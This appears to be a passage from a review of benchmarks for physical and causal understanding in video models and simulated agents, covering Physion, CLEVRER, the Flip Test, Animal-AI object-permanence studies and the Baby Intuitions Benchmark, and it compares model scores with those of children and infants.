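The vision models failed at prediction as well as perception. The probe's accuracy rose significantly when it received features from the whole clip, including the outcome, so the encoders could register at least some contacts. But adding the features that the models predicted for later frames to those from the opening 1.5 seconds did not improve the probe's accuracy, so whatever success the models had came from cues already visible in the opening.

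CSWM's lead over SVG suggests that dividing a scene into objects helps. But the best vision models had no such division built in, so the result does not single out objects as what the models lack.

Later models have nearly closed the gap in accuracy. *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) reported the best score at the time on a revised version of Physion, ahead of the original V-JEPA. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on the original 1,200 clips and compared it with DINOv2, which processes each frame as a separate still image.

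| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 75.6% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| Containment | 80.8% | 72.2% | 76.0% |
| Towers | 80.3% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| Collision | 83.8% | 70.6% | 80.3% |
| Drop | 69.7% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Cloth | 60.9% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 57.5% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 74.6% | 87.7% |
| All | 73.2% | 66.9% | 74.2% |

V-JEPA 2's overall accuracy is within a percentage point of people's, but it is only a little above chance on dominoes, where the answer depends on a chain of collisions that has not happened yet. Its majority answer also differed from the human majority on 26.4% of clips, while two random halves of the human group differed on 4.8%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on regularities in the visible scene more than on simulating what comes next. However, two unrelated systems with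 these accuracies would disagree on about 39% of clips, so V-JEPA 2 and people do share some of their errors.

The probe also complicates the comparison with humans. It was a four-layer attention network trained on about 8,000 labelled clips, whereas people had ten practice clips. Such a probe can itself learn a good deal about Physion, including which opening arrangements tend to end in contact. A stricter test leaves one scenario out of the probe's training and measures accuracy on that scenario. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used this design and found that training a video model partly on physical measurements over time raised its accuracy on the unseen scenario by 2.9 points over a version tuned on video alone.

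### Three meanings of causal understanding

A red, a blue and a green ball sit in a line on a table. Someone rolls the red ball into the blue one, the blue ball rolls into the green one, and the green ball drops off the edge. Researchers who test for "causal understanding" may be asking any of three questions about this scene.

- Predicting a change: if someone takes the blue ball away before the next roll, what will happen? Formally, this is *P*(outcome | scene, do(remove blue)), an average over everything about the scene that the viewer can't see.
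- Explaining an event: which earlier events led to the green ball's fall?
- Answering a counterfactual: in the run that just took place, would the green ball have fallen if the blue one had not been there?

The answers can differ. The collision between the red and blue balls helps explain why the green ball fell, since it set the blue ball moving. But without the blue ball, the red ball would have rolled on and hit the green ball about as hard, so the green ball would have fallen anyway.

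A model can predict this scene perfectly and still get the counterfactual wrong. If it has watched thousands of clips, all with three balls, it may have learned that any moving ball sets off the ball it hits, or only that a moving blue ball sets off a green one. Both rules fit every clip, but if the blue ball is removed, the green ball falls under the first rule and stays in place under the second.

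Clips without the blue ball would settle that, but more footage doesn't always help. Suppose the table tilts very slightly left or right, differently on each run, and the tilt leaves no trace in the video except whether the green ball falls. It falls in half the runs with a blue ball and half the runs without one. That footage is compatible with two different tables:

| | Left tilt, with blue | Left tilt, without blue | Right tilt, with blue | Right tilt, without blue |
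|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | Falls | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Second table | Falls | Stays | Stays | Falls |

After watching the blue ball knock the green one off, a viewer knows that the tilt was to the left. Without the blue ball, the green one would still have fallen from the first table but not from the second. No viewer could tell the tables apart by watching recordings, because no single run happens both with and without the blue ball. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves more generally that a world model trained only on what happened can't answer such counterfactual questions by itself, however much data or capacity it has.

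The same paper offers a partial repair for models that predict the effects of actions. If μ(*z*, *a*) is the model's prediction for action *a* in state *z*, and *z*′ is what actually happened, the estimate for a different action *b* is

*ẑ*(*b*) = *z*′ + μ(*z*, *b*) − μ(*z*, *a*)

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the hidden disturbance, and the model estimates how the effects of the two actions differ. On four simulated tasks, this method's estimates explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46%. The method works when the action and the disturbance affect objects separately and smoothly. It fails when objects make sudden contact, so it can't be used for scenes like the one with the three balls.

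A simulator avoids the difficulty because a researcher can restore the exact starting state, including the hidden tilt, remove the blue ball and run the scene again. An agent inside the simulator can't do this unless someone gives it access to the reset.

### CLEVRER's four kinds of question

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) contains 20,000 five-second simulated videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop, with over 300,000 questions about them. Descriptive questions ask what is in the video, such as the colour of the second object to enter. Explanatory questions ask what caused an event. Predictive questions ask what happens after the video ends, and counterfactual questions usually ask what would have happened without a certain object.

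CLEVRER defines "responsible" using the simulator's record, which links each collision to the earlier ones that led to it. Event A is responsible for event B if A is anywhere in the chain leading to B. An object is responsible for an event if it took part in that event or in any event leading to it. By this rule, the blue ball is responsible for the green ball's fall even though the green ball would have fallen without it. CLEVRER's explanatory questions therefore test whether a model can trace a chain of events, while its counterfactual questions test whether the model can tell if a link was necessary.

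The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered fully correctly. Except for descriptive questions, each question has up to four options, and the system must judge all of them correctly.

| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| TVQA+ | 72.0 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 4.1 |
| MAC (V+) | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
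| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

TVQA+ was the best of the ordinary networks at prediction but did worse than guessing on counterfactuals, so the gap between the two skills occurs in practice. Yi and colleagues built NS-DR from separate parts. One network finds the objects, another predicts their motion, and a program answers the question by inspecting the predicted events. To answer a counterfactual, NS-DR predicts how the remaining objects would have moved without the removed one. It scored far higher than TVQA+ and MAC (V+). Those two also received information about the separate objects in each video, but only NS-DR learned from 1,000 example programs that spell out the logic of a question. NS-DR was weakest on long simulations, in which small errors in the predicted motion build up.

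These scores are from 2019, and later systems have beaten them. Among the 16 physical-reasoning benchmarks that Melnik and colleagues surveyed, CLEVRER is the only one with all four kinds of question. Five of the 16 include counterfactuals, and in all five the system observes the scene without acting in it.

### Causal tests on real footage

Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025) based the questions in *CausalVQA* on real first-person video of activities like basketball, climbing and cooking. The benchmark has 793 multiple-choice questions, each worded two ways, and a model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. The researchers discarded questions that a language model could answer without the video.

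People scored 84.8% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.7%. The gap was wider on questions about what would happen next (83.5% to 45.2%) and on counterfactuals (76.6% to 49.5%). Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because models had to answer both wordings of a question correctly, which lowers their scores by 10 to 12 points, while each person saw only one wording. The models are more than a year old, but *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026), which has more than 3,000 questions with expert-drawn causal graphs, reports that newer models of this kind still often give plausible but wrong answers.

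Some of the questions require less reasoning than their labels suggest. One "counterfactual" question asks whether another ball would be available if the player lost the one in use. Answering it requires seeing the other ball on the blue floor near the wall, but no reasoning about causes. All the questions also depend on language, so an agent trained only on pixels and reward couldn't take the test.

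*YoCausal* needs no words from the model under test. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, played 1,232 real videos forwards and backwards to 13 video generators and recorded which direction gave the larger error. The first measure, RSI, is the share of videos on which the model finds the backward version more surprising. A model might pass merely because cars seldom drive in reverse, so the second measure compares videos that show a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with videos that don't:

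CCI = RSI(causal videos) − RSI(other videos)

Several models beat chance on the first measure. Some of the best at detecting time's direction, including LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo, scored poorly on the second. Xie and colleagues conclude that detecting the direction of time is not the same as understanding causes.

That much seems right, but CCI, the second measure, is a poor guide to what a model does understand. A perfect observer would spot every reversed video of either kind and score 100% − 100% = 0. People come close to perfect accuracy on both kinds, so their lead on CCI is small. A model may also find a vase reassembling itself stranger than a car in reverse without understanding that the hammer broke the vase. The test doesn't require a model to explain an event, predict the effect of a change, or reason about a counterfactual.

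### The Flip Test

A more direct test of causal understanding is to change one thing in a scene and see whether the prediction changes as it should. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, using 50 simulated chains of collisions in which they deleted, moved or resized an object or altered its mass. Nine video generators responded only weakly to the changes and often disturbed parts of the chain that should have stayed the same.

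*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) evaluates video-generating models on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box sits at the edge of a table, with its centre of mass a few millimetres inside the edge in one picture and a few millimetres past it in the other. The model gets one picture and a neutral text that names both possible outcomes, and generates a video. Two vision-language models, which take images or video and answer in text, judge what the video shows.

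The 1,680 pictures form three tests. The first has 300 pairs from 10 simulated and 15 real-world tasks, and a model solves a pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly. Random guessing would solve 25% of the pairs, and always giving the same answer would solve none. The second test uses four equally spaced positions, two on each side of the tipping point, so the prediction should change only between the middle two. The third moves an object through 30 positions to find where the prediction changes.

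Luo and colleagues tested 11 models: general video generators such as Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and Wan2.2, models built for physical prediction such as NVIDIA's Cosmos family, and two designed for robots. The best, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of pairs on average across the real and simulated sets. No model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. The models predicted the same future for both pictures in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones. In the second test, every model's prediction flipped about as often on the harmless steps as on the decisive one. In the third, the three video models tested showed almost no change from one end of the sweep to the other.

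The pictures contain the information needed to answer. A vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon, solved 87.3% of the real pairs just by looking at them. When it could write code to measure the image, it solved 93.3% and was right on over 99% of the pictures in the sweeps. A third version also rebuilt the scene in a physics engine, but running the simulation changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases. The difficulty in these tasks is therefore measuring the scene rather than working out the physics.

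When Luo and colleagues also told the video models which outcome to show, the best score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so the models can often generate the correct outcome but fail to predict it themselves. The researchers conclude that video world models have learned what the future looks like without learning what determines it, and that training on next-frame prediction doesn't force a model to extract the state of the scene.

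### Squaring the Flip Test with good predictions

V-JEPA 2's 73% on Physion does not necessarily conflict with these results, because a model could do well on Physion and still fail the Flip Test. Physion's clips differ from one another in many ways at once, and a rough cue, such as a tower's lean or a ball's heading, is often enough to predict the right answer. The Flip Test holds such cues fixed within each simulated pair, so a model that relied on them alone would give both pictures the same answer and get exactly one right, scoring 50% on pictures and 0% on pairs. V-JEPA 2 was not among the 11 models tested, so these results don't show whether it would fail.

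Some objections to the Flip Test are weak. The differences are small, but the simulated pairs range from close cases to clear ones, and results stayed flat across the sweeps, even at their ends. The judges make mistakes, and one matched human labels on only 79% of a sample of videos, but that is too little error to explain a gap between 31% and 93% on the real pairs. Scoring below chance means only that the models repeat themselves, not that they have physics backwards.

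A more serious limitation is that the test examines only the finished video. A generator might represent the box's overhang internally but not use it when drawing the next frame. Luo and colleagues did not look inside the networks, so their results show that the state doesn't control the output, but not whether the models "fail to learn" it, as the paper's title says. The state's lack of effect on the output is the more pressing problem for an agent's designers, because an agent that planned with such a generator would predict the same outcome for a vase pushed safely onto a shelf and a vase pushed slightly too far.

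The Flip Test partly supports Bear and colleagues, since a system that measures the scene accurately needs little else to solve these tasks. But most of the tasks only require comparing one length, angle or weight with a threshold. Physion's dominoes require following a chain of events, and even V-JEPA 2 does poorly on them.

These results don't show how an agent trained by reward would do. Ordinary video seldom shows two nearly identical scenes with opposite endings, so training penalizes a video generator little for ignoring the few millimetres that decide the outcome. An agent that loses points whenever a box falls off the table is under much stronger pressure to learn where the edge is. But it may learn this only for boxes and tables, and still be unable to predict when a ladder will tip over with somebody on it.

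## Tests of agents that act: Animal-AI and related environments

Animal-AI is a virtual laboratory where researchers test agents on tasks such as fetching a ball in a fenced arena. Unlike video prediction tests, these tasks require the agent to act. Most of the systems tested there were trained by reinforcement learning, so the results are directly relevant to agents trained in simulation. But a failure to fetch the ball is hard to interpret, because it can result from poor vision or steering as well as from a poor understanding of objects or physics.

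### The arena and the secret tests

The agent is a sphere one unit wide that moves forwards or backwards and turns six degrees at a time. Green and yellow food both give points, but green food ends the episode and yellow food usually doesn't. Red food and red floor end the episode with a loss, and orange floor makes the agent lose points faster. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes. They can also switch off the lights, which replaces the agent's view with a black image.

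In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020), Crosby, Beyret and colleagues used these parts to rebuild experiments from research on animal behaviour. In such experiments an animal shows an ability by retrieving food, and the researcher has to rule out other ways of getting it, such as following a smell or repeating a habit. Researchers therefore often count only an animal's first experience of a new apparatus. They may also stop a trial after one choice, so that the animal can't look everywhere. Crosby and colleagues limited the agent to one choice by using raised platforms, where it can drop off one side but can't climb back up to try the other.

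The testbed has 900 tests, 90 in each of ten categories. They come from 300 tasks, each in three versions with small changes such as a different starting position. The organisers of the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics kept all the tests secret. Competitors knew which objects would appear and could train on any arrangement of them, but the only feedback they got was how many tests their agents had passed.

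### What the 2019 entries could do

Sixty teams worked on their agents for four months, most using reinforcement learning. According to GoodAI, the top three entries were Trrrrr, ironbar and Sirius. Denys Makoviichuk, who built Trrrrr, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train a network with memory. PPO adjusts the agent's policy directly and learns no world model. Makoviichuk watched the agent on his own tests, then changed the training to correct its mistakes. He also gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps.

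The table gives the best scores from the results page of the Animal-AI Olympics. The first five categories mix several types of task, so the table shows one type from each.

| Category | Type of test | Best score | Achieved by | Average of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Exploring an empty arena | 18 of 18 | Five entries | 92% |
| Preferences | Waiting for a larger reward | 16 of 30 | Trrrrr | 34% |
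| Obstacles | Escaping from an enclosure | 9 of 18 | Sirius, DeepFox | 27% |
| Avoidance | Orange floor | 18 of 24 | Three entries | 62% |
| Spatial reasoning | Working out where food must be | 7 of 27 | DeepFox | 17% |
| Generalisation | All | 49 of 90 | Trrrrr | 36% |
| Internal models | All (lights go out) | 52 of 90 | Trrrrr | 44% |
| Object permanence | All | 23 of 90 | ironbar | 9% |
| Numerosity | All | 45 of 90 | Three entries | 43% |
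| Causal reasoning | All (pushing objects as tools) | 10 of 90 | DeepFox | 2% |

As a baseline for these scores, Crosby and colleagues wrote a simple program that adds up the colours on the left and right of the image, then steers towards food and away from red. It passed 41% of the numerosity tests, so the best entry's 50% is weak evidence of a sense of number. It passed none of the object permanence tests, which makes ironbar's score of 23 more impressive. But it also failed every test that required a detour around a barrier, so some of ironbar's advantage may come from its ability to get around barriers.

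In the tests of support and gravity, the entries that beat the baseline overall averaged only 31%, against the baseline's 41%. When Crosby and colleagues watched the agents, they found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mainly with food on the ground. The low scores therefore don't show that the agents had no grasp of how things fall.

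### Children and agents on forty tasks

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compares 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition. The children played four tasks from each category as an online game. The researchers excluded children and agents that failed at least half of the four easiest tasks, so the comparison leaves out agents that could not reach food in the open.

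Children earned 61% of the available points on average, and agents earned 34%. The groups did not differ significantly on the food and preference tasks, but children did significantly better in the other eight categories. At least six children solved every task. Trrrrr and ironbar, the two best agents, outscored only about a fifth of the children.

The agents' mistakes suggest that they relied on surface features. They did much worse on a simple food-finding task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours. When food lay behind a transparent barrier, Trrrrr and ironbar drove into the barrier and kept pushing. In one object permanence task, the food dropped into a hole and Trrrrr circled on the large ramp instead of searching for it. The reward for moving upwards may explain this better than the lack of a concept of hidden food.

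Agents beat the average child on some tasks. In another object permanence task, food rolled out of a red zone and behind a wall. Ironbar succeeded, while Trrrrr and the average child did poorly. Both agents also beat the average child on two of the four tasks in which the lights went out. The agents had an advantage in those tasks because they received their own speed as numbers, while the children had to read it from the screen. The children had advantages too, since they got twice as much time and could learn from one task to the next.

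In two of the causal reasoning tasks, the player has to move a hook-shaped block to drag food out of a red zone. Most children did badly on these, although a 1978 study found that human infants can solve a real string-pulling task at around 42 weeks. Children of six and over presumably understand that pulling one end of an object moves the other. The virtual version is awkward because the agent can't pull. It has to turn its back on the food and push, or reverse into the handle, and the hook is too large to see all at once. A bad result may therefore reflect these difficulties rather than a missing concept, in agents as well as in children.

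The children played at home without an experimenter present, so some may have had help or technical trouble. Their scores varied with video game experience but not clearly with age, which suggests the game measured skill with the controls as well as reasoning. The researchers also had no details of how most of the agents were trained.

Voudouris and colleagues later trained two agents on the testbed itself, as described in their 2023 account of the platform. One used PPO and the other used Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model and uses its predictions to choose actions. Each trained for 25 million steps on one version of every task, then took all 900 tests, a third of which it had already seen. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition and PPO 61st, just below an agent that acts at random. Dreamer-v3 beat the random agent in four categories, but not in object permanence.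 PPO's result is little evidence about any particular concept, because an agent that does worse than chance after practising on the test has a problem with learning in general.

### Cups, holes and rolling balls

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more focused test. It used three kinds of task from O-PIAAGETS, a large set of object permanence tests for Animal-AI, along with control tasks in which the ball stays in view.

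In the cup task, adapted from a test for primates, the agent watches a ball drop into one of three walled areas. The agent can enter an area by a ramp but can't get back out, so it gets only one choice. In the control versions, the walls are transparent or missing.

In the grid task, also from the primate test, the agent stands on a large ramp and watches the ball fall into one of four, eight or twelve holes in the floor. The agent then has to go to that hole and drop in. The control version has shallow holes, so the ball stays visible.

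The third task comes from Chiandetti and Vallortigara's experiment with newly hatched chicks. A ball rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and goes behind a wall, or stays in view in the control version. The experimenters freeze the agent until the ball has finished rolling. In some versions they also switch off the lights while the ball is still equally far from both sides. When the lights return, the agent has to work out where the ball went, either from the direction it was rolling or from the fact that only one wall is big enough to hide it.

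The tasks complement one another because a simple rule that works on some fails on others. An agent that goes to where it last saw the ball can do well with the cups and holes, but it fails in the blackout, much as it would when the table turns in the theoretical cup game. An agent that always looks behind the largest wall passes many of the chick tasks, but this rule does not help when there are three equal walls or holes in the floor.

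Voudouris and colleagues trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 on five curricula each, which produced ten agents. The basic tasks include reaching a visible ball, climbing a ramp and avoiding red floor.

| Curriculum | Training tasks | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All basic tasks | 2 million |
| 2 | All basic tasks and 300 controls | 4 million |
| 3 | All basic tasks and all controls | 8 million |
| 4 | All basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 hidden-ball tasks | 6 million |
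| 5 | All basic tasks, all controls and 300 hidden-ball tasks | 10 million |

The agents then took 4,202 tests, 1,830 of them with a hidden ball. The researchers compared the agents with five kinds of random agent and with a rule-follower, a hand-written program that approaches any food it sees, avoids red floor and steers around walls. The rule-follower has no memory, so it can't keep track of a ball that has gone out of sight.

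Thirty children aged 4 to 7 played a smaller set of tasks with a hand-held controller, helping "Farmer John" find apples. They had 38 hidden-ball tasks: 10 with cups, 10 with holes and 18 of the chick type.

The table shows the percentage of tests passed by the comparison groups, the best PPO agent on the basic tasks and all the Dreamer-v3 agents. The numbers after the agents' names refer to the curricula.

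| | Basic | Cups, hidden | Cups, visible | Grid, hidden | Grid, visible | Chick, hidden | Chick, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34.44 | 6.65 | 12.50 | 3.27 | 8.72 | 3.08 | 7.15 |
| PPO, 1 | 75.20 | 0.00 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 28.33 | 0.00 | 11.57 |
| Dreamer-v3, 1 | 80.49 | 2.12 | 4.17 | 3.65 | 44.17 | 6.73 | 12.86 |
| Dreamer-v3, 2 | 9.35 | 0.00 | 3.24 | 3.13 | 42.92 | 4.76 | 20.15 |
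| Dreamer-v3, 3 | 18.29 | 0.00 | 1.16 | 5.73 | 70.42 | 21.43 | 40.58 |
| Dreamer-v3, 4 | 10.98 | 7.01 | 6.48 | 5.73 | 20.83 | 25.40 | 26.62 |
| Dreamer-v3, 5 | 9.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 9.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rule-follower | 98.54 | 11.46 | 41.76 | 3.85 | 58.00 | 48.57 | 68.38 |
| Children | 98.61 | 60.78 | 47.22 | 69.18 | 70.83 | 68.18 | 70.83 |

On tasks where balls were hidden in cups, children passed 60.78% and the best trained agent passed 7.01%, about the same as the random agents. The best trained agent did this poorly even though it had practised on some of the hidden-ball tasks. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence, but they limit their conclusion about the trained agents to "the parameters and curricula used in this study".

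### Whether the agents lacked the concept

The conclusion that none of the agents showed object permanence is sound, but it is much less clear that they failed because they lacked it.

The cup results are the least informative. No trained agent passed more than 6.48% of the cup tasks in which the ball stayed visible, while the random agents passed 12.50%. An agent that can't reach a visible ball will also fail when the ball is hidden, whether or not it represents hidden objects. An agent that reliably climbed one of the three ramps at random would have done better than the trained agents, passing about a third of the hidden-ball tasks. The trained agents' main difficulty was probably getting into any cup.

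Results on the basic tasks suggest a problem with the training itself. Every curriculum included all of these tasks, but Dreamer-v3 passed 80% of them after the first curriculum and no more than 18% after any of the others. The random agents passed 34%. Adding harder tasks seems to have damaged the simple skills that the harder tasks depend on.

Training was also short compared with that of Trrrrr (70 million steps) and ironbar (20 million). The first curriculum lasted two million steps, which can be too few even for simple behaviour. In the 2023 experiments by Voudouris and colleagues, a PPO agent trained for that long never learned to press a button that released food. The 2024 study also reports only one agent for each combination of method and curriculum, so an unlucky training run could explain any single row of the table.

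The grid results are better evidence for a missing concept. After the third curriculum, Dreamer-v3 passed 70.42% of the tasks with shallow holes, nearly the same as the children, so it could see the ball, steer to it and drop into the hole. With deep holes it passed only 5.73%. The rule-follower, which has no memory, fell similarly, from 58.00% to 3.85%.

The drop in performance with deep holes may reflect the unfamiliarity of the tasks as well as the hidden ball. The third curriculum included every control task and no hidden-ball tasks, so the agent had practised on the shallow-hole tasks it later passed but had never met the deep holes. A fairer comparison would hold back some of the shallow-hole tasks during training. If the agent passed those and still failed with deep holes, unfamiliarity alone could not explain the difference.

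The chick tasks have the opposite problem, because an agent can pass them without object permanence. The rule-follower found the hidden ball in 48.57% of them, nearly twice the rate of the best trained agent, Dreamer-v3, at 25.40%. The arena has only one or two walls, so an agent that keeps steering around obstacles will often come across the ball. Dreamer-v3 scored far above the random agents' 3.08%, but this is not evidence of object permanence, because a program without memory did much better.

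The same standard applies to the children. They beat the rule-follower by about 20 points on the chick tasks, 49 on the cup tasks and 65 on the hole tasks, so the cup and hole tasks provide most of the evidence that the children tracked the ball. They scored higher on hidden cups than on visible ones, probably because they played only one visible cup task, during the tutorial, when they were still learning the controls.

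### Measuring several abilities at once

Each comparison so far separates one possible cause of failure from another. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* describes a way to separate many causes at once, using differences in what the tasks demand. For example, the ball may be far away but visible in one task, and close but hidden in another.

Suppose that an agent passes a hidden-ball task only if it manages both to reach the ball and to keep track of it. If it reaches balls with probability *N* and keeps track of them with probability *O*, then

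*P*(pass) = *N* × *O*

An agent that passes 36% of hidden-ball tasks might navigate poorly but have a good grasp of hidden objects (*N* = 0.4, *O* = 0.9), or the reverse (*N* = 0.9, *O* = 0.4). Nothing is hidden in the controls, so *O* is 1 and the expected pass rate is 40% under the first explanation and 90% under the second. If the agent passes nine of ten controls, that result has a probability of about 0.0016 under the first explanation and 0.39 under the second, which favours the second by about 250 to 1.

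The full method replaces these two fixed numbers with a network of abilities and task features, which the researchers call a measurement layout. Each ability has a level, and the probability of success rises smoothly as the level exceeds what the task demands. In the simplest version, the chance of reaching the food is

*σ*(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + side bias)

where *σ* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and "behind" is 1 if the food starts behind the agent, ½ if it is to the side and 0 if it is in front. The bias term allows for an agent that tends to turn one way. For hidden balls, the demand is the number of possible hiding places multiplied by the time out of sight. The layout multiplies together the chances of success at each part of the task, since good eyesight can't make up for bad steering. A computer then works backwards from one agent's passes and failures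 to the ability levels that best explain them. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* stresses that this needs no comparison with a population of other agents.

The researchers first applied the method to 68 entries from the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 simple food-finding tests. Two entries, Thursday and MadStorks, passed almost the same share of tests (30% and 28%), but the method estimated that Thursday was the better navigator and had a strong bias towards turning right. The researchers also predicted results on tests they had left out of the analysis. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tests, these predictions were better than assuming that the average pass rate would hold.

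Nobody knew the true abilities of those entries, so a second experiment used 30 artificial agents whose abilities were known. One team specified the agents and generated their results on object permanence tests. Another team, which did not know the specifications, tried to infer them from the results. It described about 75% of the agents correctly, and was particularly good at identifying agents that had object permanence but failed for another reason, such as trouble with ramps or red floor.

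The analysis did not identify the "fraudsters", such as agents that went to where they had last seen the food, because the method can compare only explanations that someone has built into it. The same limitation caused an error with an agent that had solid object permanence in the cup tasks but passed only 10% of the other tasks. The layout had no variable for the type of task, so the analysis indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which happened to be absent from the cup tasks.

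The 2024 results show how this could mislead. Dividing the hidden-ball score by the control score gives a rough estimate of *O*, which in the grid task is 0.98 for the children (69.18/70.83) and 0.08 for Dreamer-v3 after the third curriculum (5.73/70.42). Dreamer-v3's estimate is no better than picking a hole at random, which would succeed one time in four with four holes and one time in twelve with twelve.

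For the chick task, the estimate is 0.96 for the children and 0.95 (25.40/26.62) for Dreamer-v3 after the fourth curriculum. The agent may keep track of hidden balls as well as a child does and only steer worse. However, it trained on some of the hidden-ball tasks, so it may instead have learned a habit of going behind a wall, which would produce the same ratio. Researchers could test this with tasks in which the ball rolls away from the larger wall, or by checking whether the agent's path leads straight to the right place. The 2024 study recorded the paths but does not report them.

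### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (*A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, 2024) had three language models control the Animal-AI agent: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each turn the model received a picture of the arena and the agent's remaining health, and wrote a short script using three commands. "Go" moved the agent, "Turn" rotated it, and "Think" let the model describe the scene and write out a plan. The model received the next picture only after the agent had carried out the script. Each model made three attempts at each of the 40 tasks that the children had played in 2022.

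The models could complete tasks like these without extra training, but children did better. All three models are more than two years old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Even a perfect score would not show that reward in a simulator produces a concept of an object, because these language models had already learned from human text. They also had a written record of the whole episode, which an ordinary Animal-AI agent doesn't get. A model that has written "the ball went behind the left wall" can read that later, so it doesn't have to keep the ball's position in its internal activity. But the language models couldn't see where they were going until each script ended, so some of their failures may come from the controls.

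### Success in other simulated worlds

DARPA, the US military's research agency, also drew on infant psychology for its Machine Common Sense programme. In some of the programme's tests, an agent searches a simulated room for an object. In others, it watches scenes and must detect impossible events. Using both can show whether a system's searches are consistent with what surprises it. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which the programme helped to fund, concerns other agents' goals instead of hidden objects.

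Dreamer 4, the 2025 successor to Dreamer-v3, is a much more capable agent than those in the 2024 study. It learned a world model of the building game Minecraft from recorded play and practised only inside that model. It was then able to obtain diamonds in the real game, which takes a long chain of actions. A model that predicts the game well enough to plan in it must capture a good deal about how objects behave.

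But success in Minecraft does not show that an agent has object permanence. Dreamer-v3 was already among the best agents at Minecraft when it failed the Animal-AI tests. A player can often find a lost object by looking around, and there is no matched version of the game with everything in view for comparison. Dreamer 4 also learned from recordings of people, who go back for things they have left out of sight, so it could copy some of this behaviour without tracking the objects. A better test would be to train Dreamer 4 until it reliably passed new versions of the cup and grid tasks with the ball in view, and then hide the ball.

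## Tests of whether models tell agents from objects

The Animal-AI tasks involve balls, which move only when something moves them. An agent that shares its world with other creatures also has to predict things that pursue goals. Most tests of this ability use models that only watch short animations, so their results are indirect evidence about agents trained in simulation. A few experiments have examined agents that earn reward alongside other agents.

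### What infants expect of agents

These tests also began with infants, and *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) reviews the studies behind them. In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand repeatedly reaching left for a ball instead of right for a bear. She then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the leftward movement was more familiar. They seem to have understood that the hand had been reaching for the ball rather than for a particular place.

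Infants also expect agents to take short routes. In the 1995 experiment with the jumping figure, they were surprised when the figure still jumped after the barrier was gone. It is less clear whether they expect an agent that has made pointless detours from the start to become efficient. The 1995 experiment found no such expectation, but a 2017 study found one when a new obstacle appeared.

Infants also seem to know that preferences belong to individuals. At nine and thirteen months, they looked longer when an actor reached for a toy that the same actor had been passing over, but they showed no particular expectation when a different actor reached for it.

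### A trial of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The benchmark turns these studies into animations for both infants and machines. The agent is a simple shape, without eyes or limbs, that moves around a grid seen from above.

In the version based on Woodward's study, the viewer first sees eight clips. In each, the agent starts from the same spot and goes to one of two objects, say a ball rather than a cube. The ball is always in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places, and the viewer sees two endings. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new path to the ball. In the unexpected ending, it takes its usual path to the usual place, where the cube now is. A viewer that has only memorised the path will wrongly be more surprised by the expected ending.

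A network's score for a clip is its highest surprise on any frame. Before the test, the networks train on 28,000 simpler episodes with only expected endings. In some, agents walk around barriers to reach an object, and in others, an agent keeps choosing the same one of two objects right beside it. To pass the test, a network has to combine what it learned from these episodes.

### Infants and networks on six tasks

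In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave the benchmark to 58 infants aged 11 months, who watched at home over Zoom. The infants completed 288 sessions, or 47 to 49 per task. The researchers compared them with three networks. BC-MLP and BC-RNN both predict the agent's next move, but BC-MLP processes earlier frames separately, while BC-RNN processes them in order. The third network predicts the next frame of the video.

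In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants had no real preference.

| Task | Surprising event | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The objects swap places and the agent goes to the other object | Looked longer (*p* = 0.049) | BC-MLP expected the old place; the others expected neither |
| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, not a new one, switches to the other object | No reliable difference (*p* = 0.071, in the wrong direction) | No difference |
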